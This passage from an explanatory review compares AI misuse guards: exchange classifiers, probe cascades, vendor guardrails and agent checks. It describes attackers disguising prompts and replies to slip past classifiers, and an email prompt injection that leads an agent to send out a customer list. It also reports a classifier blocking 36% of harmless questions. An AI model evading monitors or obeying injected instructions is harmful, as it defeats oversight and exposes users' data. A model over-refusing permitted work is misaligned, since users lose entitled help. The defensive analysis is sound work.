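These gains amount to five and two prompts out of 720, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure the gains. They also tried choosing thresholds on 60% of the prompts and testing on the rest. The tiered system that did best on the 60% used no reviews. On the remaining prompts, it and the input check each answered 2.8% of the harmful-labelled prompts and refused 14% of the safe ones, although the researchers had capped refusals at 10% when choosing the thresholds.

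### What the study can and can't settle

The study's labels apply to the prompts, so an output check is counted as failing when it passes a harmless answer to a prompt labelled unsafe. For example, the reply to "Where can I find people to shoot?" got a harm score of only 0.01. Some of the 14 answers that the lower input threshold prevented may also have been harmless, so the equal-cost comparison probably overstates how well the input check performs.

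Jev also scored each reply without access to the prompt. One safe prompt was a question about how to stage a massacre for a TV show. The question scored 0.41 and the reply 0.64, so the tiered system blocked the reply. A guard with access to the question would have had evidence that the reply was about fiction. One of the researchers read all 13 replies that the reviews had blocked and judged seven harmful and six safe.

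The results also depend on the small target model, because one that refused more often would have produced fewer harmful replies for either check to stop. The researchers also limited replies to 120 tokens, which may have cut some off before they became harmful.

The paper doesn't report results for an output check alone, but the researchers scored all 774 replies that weren't refusals and released results for each prompt, so others should be able to calculate them. The published counts give only a best case. With a threshold of 0.50, an output check alone would have let through at least 29 answers to prompts labelled harmful (4.0%), because the reviews in the tiered system passed that many. A system with only this check would also have declined at least nine safe questions (3.6%), counting the six blocked replies and the model's three recorded refusals.

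The real figures could be much worse. Of the 527 replies to prompts labelled harmful, 480 were to prompts that scored 0.90 or more, and the paper doesn't give the scores of those 480 replies. An output check might have stopped nearly all of them or very few. Calculating the rate from the released scores would show which, but not how many of the replies were harmful.

### Why separate classifiers left gaps

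Anthropic's 2025 system used an input classifier to check the prompt and an output classifier to check the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks on that design. Some attackers disguised their requests so that the input classifier saw only harmless text. Others got the target model to disguise its reply, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not read.

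These disguises also made the target model less capable. When the researchers tested two of them with Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This loss offers some protection, but the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

An exchange classifier addresses both gaps by reading the prompt and the reply together. It first scores the prompt alone. As the target model writes, the classifier scores the reply in small batches of tokens, together with the prompt. It stores its calculations for earlier text so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each batch. A request that looked harmless can become recognisable as harmful once the model starts to answer it, and coded language in the reply is easier to spot when the classifier has the user's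 request as context.

The researchers found that their input classifier already worked well as an exchange classifier, so they used it unchanged.

### What the exchange classifier gained

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. Attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

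In the table, cost means the extra computing the guards require, scaled so that the separate classifiers equal 100. The refusal column shows the share of real traffic each system would refuse, including any correct refusals.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
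| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade starting with an activation probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Compared with the separate classifiers, the exchange classifier had about half the rate of high-risk attacks and refused about half as much traffic. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

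However, few attacks succeeded. If the two systems were equally robust and every attempt were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had eight successful high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts. Under the same assumptions, a gap that large between them and the separate classifiers would occur about 4% of the time. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, so even this evidence is weaker than the 4% figure suggests.

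The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read replies than the old output classifier did, which explains why it needed more compute and may explain some of its advantage. The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. The researchers don't think this difference in protected models mattered much, because in earlier tests, robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

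In the tests of both cascades, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level. But experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find such attacks on the cascade of two exchange classifiers.

The last system in the table would have refused 0.05% of traffic over a month of real use, compared with the 0.38-percentage-point rise that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Most of that improvement probably came from better training or different thresholds rather than from reading whole exchanges, since the separate classifiers in the 2026 tests refused only 0.073%.

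### How a cascade saves so much computing

A cascade's cost per exchange is roughly

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap guard, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and e is the share of traffic that the cheap guard passes on. In the cascade of two exchange classifiers, the cheap one cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the expensive guard costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, and the cheap guard accounts for 77% of it.

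The final system replaces the low-compute guard with a probe that reads the target model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which brings total compute to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier total. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that begin with a probe.

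When the probe passes an exchange on, the system doesn't simply adopt the expensive classifier's verdict. It combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm and a positive score means a higher chance. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 (88%) and the classifier gives it −3 (5%). The final score is −0.25, or about 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would let the exchange through, whereas a system that blocked whenever either check flagged an exchange would stop it.

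Averaging two guards' scores works best when the guards make different mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the expensive classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with the expensive classifier let fewer attacks through than averaging the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the same attempts, so the reported gain is somewhat optimistic.

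### One false alarm limit for both sides of a conversation

A guard that follows the whole exchange still needs a rule for how suspicious to be of each speaker. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use separate thresholds for the user and the model but limit their combined false alarms. Their guard is a probe that reads the activations of Beam, a model made by the company Reflection AI, and it looks for help with cyberattacks. They set its thresholds in three steps:

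1. Find the threshold for user requests and the threshold for the model's work that would each flag 1% or 5% of harmless passages.
2. Count a conversation as flagged if any passage in it crosses the threshold for its speaker.
3. Raise or lower both thresholds by the same amount until the guard flags no more than the chosen share of harmless conversations, either 1% or 5%.

The last step matters because false alarms add up over a long conversation, and a single one can interrupt the user. The researchers set thresholds for three general-purpose language models in the same way, so all four guards had the same limit. The table shows results for the 5% limit. Harmful help includes the model's reasoning and its use of software tools.

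| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmful help caught | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 94.7% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.9% | 67.5% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.4% | 52.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

The guards' scores are much closer together in the last column than in the other columns. A conversation counts as caught there if the guard flags it anywhere, so a guard can miss much of the harmful help and still score well. That measure may be enough for an operator who only wants to find abusive users, but one who wants to stop the model as soon as it starts to help needs the scores in the middle column.

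The probe still seems more likely to flag harmless text when the surrounding conversation contains harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless passages in such conversations, but only 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless ones. Some of those flags may have been correct, because many of the supposedly harmless passages looked harmful when the researchers read a selection.

They also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Of all attempts, 8.27% had succeeded without the probe, and only 0.56% had succeeded and were still unflagged by the end of the reply. The probe raised most of its flags before the model began its answer, which suggests that monitoring the answer added relatively little here. But the attackers hadn't known about the probe. Attackers who could test their prompts against it would probably find more that it didn't flag before the answer began, leaving more to catch in the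 answer.

### Formal limits

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that, if certain cryptographic puzzles are hard to solve quickly, some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. It proves a similar limit for output filters, even slower ones, when there is no direct way to measure whether an answer is harmful. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce any text, a guard can enforce a policy without error only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. They do not establish a minimum average error rate.

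## Where do deployed systems put their checks, and what changes for agents?

Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, which run language models for other companies, let operators check the user's message, the model's reply or both. OpenAI's developer toolkit and Anthropic's most capable public model also have checks on both messages and replies. An agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, also needs other checks because web pages and files reach the model after the user's message has been checked, and the harm may come from what the agent does rather than what it writes.

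### What happens after a flag

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical sequence. Bedrock checks the request against all the operator's policies at once. If it finds a violation, it discards the target model's work and returns a message the operator wrote in advance. Otherwise it checks the reply, and can replace it with the preset message or mask only the sensitive part. A delivery company's customer could then get a useful answer with another person's phone number masked.

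AWS automatically updates the models behind these checks, so an operator's detection and false positive rates can change even when the operator has changed nothing. AWS recommends continued testing.

Microsoft lets Azure operators choose whether to only label flagged text or also block it. Labelling alone is useful for trying a guard on real traffic before it can interrupt anyone. Azure doesn't offer label-only mode for agents, so a flag on an agent's text always blocks it.

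Azure's severity settings are easy to get backwards. By the definitions in Microsoft's overview, "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "High" flags only the most severe content, so Low should block the most. But the same page calls Low the least restrictive setting and High the most restrictive.

Azure's Prompt Shields look for two kinds of attempts to manipulate the model, and each check runs at only some positions. The check for attacks in the user's own message runs only on the input. The check for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages runs on the input and on the results that tools return. Neither check runs on the final reply, because these attacks target the model rather than come from it. But a reply passed to a second agent could still carry a hidden instruction.

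In OpenAI's toolkit, a flag on the request or the final reply raises an error that stops the run, and the developer's code determines what the user gets next. These checks can also serve purposes other than safety. The example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* blocks requests for a customer support agent to do maths homework.

When Anthropic's biology classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, the company sends the request to a less capable model. SC Media reported that Anthropic also rerouted some cybersecurity requests, sending them to Claude Opus 4.8. The user may still get an answer, so a false alarm can lead to a worse answer rather than a refusal. A false refusal rate that counted only unanswered questions would leave out these worse answers.

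### Anthropic's wide safety margin

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

Fable 5's safeguards had two stages. The first screened the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier formed the second, much like the probe cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block:

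| Kind of request | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by trying to break in | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many, but still block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow, apart from false alarms |

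Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls the blocked borderline area the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The second row shows why a better classifier wouldn't fully solve the problem. A security consultant and a criminal may send the same message, though only the consultant has permission to attack the system. Checking who the customer is, as Anthropic does before giving access to Mythos, supplies information that the message lacks.

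The wide margin led the classifier to block some users' harmless requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026, found that it blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%). The questions were sampled across subjects from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, so the rate on ordinary traffic was probably quite different. The rate may also have changed since the test, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

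Anthropic had expected many false alarms for biologists, and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, but kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The percentage doesn't measure how many of the requests the classifiers stopped blocking were harmless.

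Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. The company had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the highest of five severity levels on a scale it has drafted for cybersecurity. The level depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

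A jailbreak gets the lowest severity level if it only helps someone find a flaw that every scanner already detects, no matter how thoroughly it defeats the guard. An ordinary violation rate could count it the same as a critical one. A system with no critical jailbreaks can therefore still have many smaller failures.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by late 2026 the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as explaining that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

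### What each position costs

When Bedrock blocks a request, AWS charges the operator for the input check but not for the target model. When Bedrock blocks a reply, AWS charges for both checks and for the blocked reply.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an exchange with the average prompt and reply lengths in Sharma and colleagues' sample would cost about 17.9 cents, including 15.5 cents for reading the prompt. An input check that finishes before the model starts could save the full 17.9 cents. An output check that stops the reply early could save at most part of the 2.4 cents spent on generating it.

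Those savings are small if the check blocks few requests. A million exchanges of that length would cost about $179,000. Cunningham and colleagues' final system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic, and blocking that share at the input would save about $89. A guard that added 1% to the bill would cost about $1,790. Saving on generation costs is therefore a weak reason to add an input check unless it blocks a large share of traffic, as a filter that stops homework requests to a support agent might.

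Delay usually matters more. An operator can hide the delay of an input check by running it alongside the target model. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing model traffic, does this and cancels the model's work as soon as the check fails. But a model reads the prompt before it writes its first word, so in a long exchange the cancellation may come after the most expensive part of the work.

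The next table compares the arrangements using a hypothetical reply. The model writes the reply in ten batches that take half a second each, and every check takes 0.2 seconds.

| Arrangement | First text appears after | Full reply after | Work saved if the check blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 5.0 s | – |
| Input check before the model starts | 0.7 s | 5.2 s | All of it |
| Input check in parallel | 0.5 s | 5.0 s | Most of the reply, but perhaps not the reading of the prompt |
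| Output check on the finished reply | 5.2 s | 5.2 s | None |
| Output check on each batch while the model writes the next | 0.7 s | 5.2 s | The rest of the reply |

The choice between running an input check before the model starts and running it in parallel depends on the guard's speed. The fastest guard that Khatri and colleagues cite takes 4 milliseconds, so running it first would add no noticeable delay. The slowest takes 1,430 milliseconds. Running it first would make the first text appear after 1.93 seconds instead of 0.5, so a parallel check would be much more attractive.

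Redpanda's gateway, which sits between applications and model providers, checks most streamed replies in batches. If the guard blocks a batch, the stream ends and the user gets a preset message in place of that batch but keeps the earlier ones.

### What agents change

An agent works in a loop. As Datadog describes it, the software merges new input with stored context, builds a prompt, and then either sends the prompt to the model or uses a tool, repeating these steps until the agent has a final answer. A check on the user's message runs before the loop starts, so it can't cover input that enters later.

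Suppose a user asks an office assistant to read the day's emails and answer anything urgent. One email contains a hidden instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction in third-party text that the model mistakes for one from its user. The table lists, in order, each point where a guard could check the task.

| Point | What the guard reads | What it should find |
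|---|---|---|
| User's message | "Answer anything urgent in today's email" | Nothing wrong |
| First tool call | Open the inbox | Nothing wrong |
| Tool result | The emails, including the hidden instruction | A command inside text that should only inform |
| Second tool call | Send the customer list to an outside address | An action that the user didn't ask for |
| Final reply | "I've answered two urgent emails" | Nothing wrong |

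Here the customer list would be gone even if an input check and an output check both gave the correct label. Azure's guardrails for agents therefore check the user's message, each tool call, each tool result and the final reply. The checks on tool calls and tool results are still in preview and work only with tools that support moderation.

A guard on tool results looks for suspicious text, but a guard on tool calls has to judge whether an action fits the task. For example, emailing a customer list is fine if the user asked for it. Microsoft's task adherence check, now in preview, examines the user's query, the system's instructions, the planned tool calls and the agent's response together. OpenAI's guardrail library makes a similar comparison before and after each tool call, but checks for jailbreaks and personal data at the agent's input and output instead.

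Deciding which text to check is harder for agents than for chatbots. Bedrock lets developers tag the user's part of a prompt so that the guard skips search results, system instructions and earlier conversation. This could avoid the problem She and colleagues found, in which harmless passages changed a guard's verdict on the question. But the skipped search results might contain an indirect injection, so an operator who uses the tags would need to check them separately. Bedrock allows this because, according to AWS, an application can run a guardrail without calling a model.

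To check an agent's actions, OpenAI recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. This advice is for cybersecurity work, but it makes sense more widely, because an email that misled the agent might also mislead a reviewer that reads it.

### How reliable are checks inside the loop?

In 2024, Meta published early figures for Prompt Guard, which checks for both jailbreaks and indirect injections. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported that it detected 99.9% of jailbreaks but only 71.4% of indirect injections. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* recommended it particularly for third-party content.

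That comparison favors jailbreak detection, because the jailbreaks came from the same distribution as the detector's training data, while the indirect injections came from a separate cybersecurity benchmark. Unfamiliar examples probably explain part of the gap. The 99.9% figure is also a poor guide to jailbreak detection in practice, because Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request as well in Xin and colleagues' later test.

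Another reason indirect injections may be harder to detect, which *CYBERSECEVAL 3* mentions, is that some are so specific to one application that a general detector will miss them. For example, "Mark this invoice as paid" is an ordinary sentence in an accounting department's email. It is an attack only if the sender has no right to give that order and the agent can carry it out.

Llama Guard 3, Meta's larger guard, had the opposite problem with tool use. As an output check, it caught 88.4% of harmful items involving tools but wrongly flagged 17.6% of harmless ones, compared with 4.0% of harmless English text. If one action in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held, an operator would get about 200 false alarms for every correct flag.

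Meta also tested a compressed version of the guard, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. The false positive rate on tool use fell to 15.5%, and recall fell to 86.5%. Compression barely changed the guard's accuracy, so it could reduce the memory needed to check every step.

Later tests suggest actions are still hard to judge. In the 2026 study of household robots, Llama Guard wrongly flagged safe plans far more often than safe instructions. In Alfano and colleagues' test on cyberattacks, the general-purpose models caught a much smaller share of the model's harmful help than of the harmful requests, while the activation probe did almost equally well on both. A guard trained for the task may do far better on actions than a general one, though neither study tested ordinary office work.

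False alarms also accumulate because an agent's work goes through many checks. A task with 20 tool calls has 42 checks if the operator uses all four points: one for the user's message, two for each tool call and one for the reply. With a 1% false positive rate at each check and independent errors, the chance that at least one check would wrongly flag a harmless task is 34%. Lowering that chance to about 4% would require a false positive rate of 0.1% per check.

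Checks also add delay. If the agent has to wait for every check, 42 checks would take between 0.2 seconds and a minute in total at the speeds that Khatri and colleagues cite. An operator can reduce both problems by checking only the calls that could do damage, such as making a payment. Reading a public weather forecast rarely needs a check before the call.

### Stopping an action

Running an input check in parallel with the model is riskier for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent might send an email before the check finishes. A chatbot that starts early wastes some computing if the check rejects the input. OpenAI therefore advises developers to finish the check first when starting the agent early would be too costly or risky.

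A check on a tool call has to finish before the tool runs, so according to TrueFoundry's documentation, it adds its full delay to the time of the call. But if the call fails the check, the tool doesn't run. A check after the tool has run can't undo a payment, but it can keep a harmful web page out of the agent's next prompt.

Developers also have to decide what the agent does after a block. By default, OpenAI's guardrail library rejects only the blocked call or result and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Developers can choose to stop the whole run instead. The default makes false alarms less disruptive because the agent can finish the rest of its work. Stopping is safer if an injection has taken over the agent, which may otherwise try another way to reach the attacker's goal.

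Toolkits offer other responses. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes guards that can remove sensitive text, ask for another attempt, or hold a tool call until someone approves it. OpenAI's toolkit has a similar approval step, which pauses the run before the action and saves the run's state, so a person can approve or reject the call hours later and the agent continues from the same point.

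For authorised security testing, OpenAI recommends checking each sensitive action against a written agreement stating which systems the agent may test and when. The software should deny anything outside the agreement and ask a human reviewer about unclear cases. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the action shouldn't go ahead.

### Several agents in a chain

Many products divide a task among several agents, and a check on one may not cover the others. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guards run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guards only for the agent that produces the final answer.

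Suppose a shop has a reception agent that passes customers to a refund agent, which passes its result to a third agent that writes the reply. A developer might attach both an input guard and an output guard to the refund agent, because it is the one that can move money. Neither guard would run, because the refund agent is neither the first agent in the chain nor the last.

OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that makes the change. According to its toolkit documentation, a guard attached to the refund tool runs on every call to it, so it would work whichever agent asked for the refund. It would cover only that tool, so if another tool could issue store credit, the developer would need to protect that one separately.

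On Azure, adding a guardrail to an agent can unintentionally remove checks. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model, but a custom guardrail replaces the model's settings completely. In Microsoft's example, the model has a check for violent content set to High. A developer gives the agent a guardrail that checks for violence at the Low setting, and only in user messages and final replies. Azure then applies the Low setting to those messages and replies, and doesn't scan tool calls or their results for violence.
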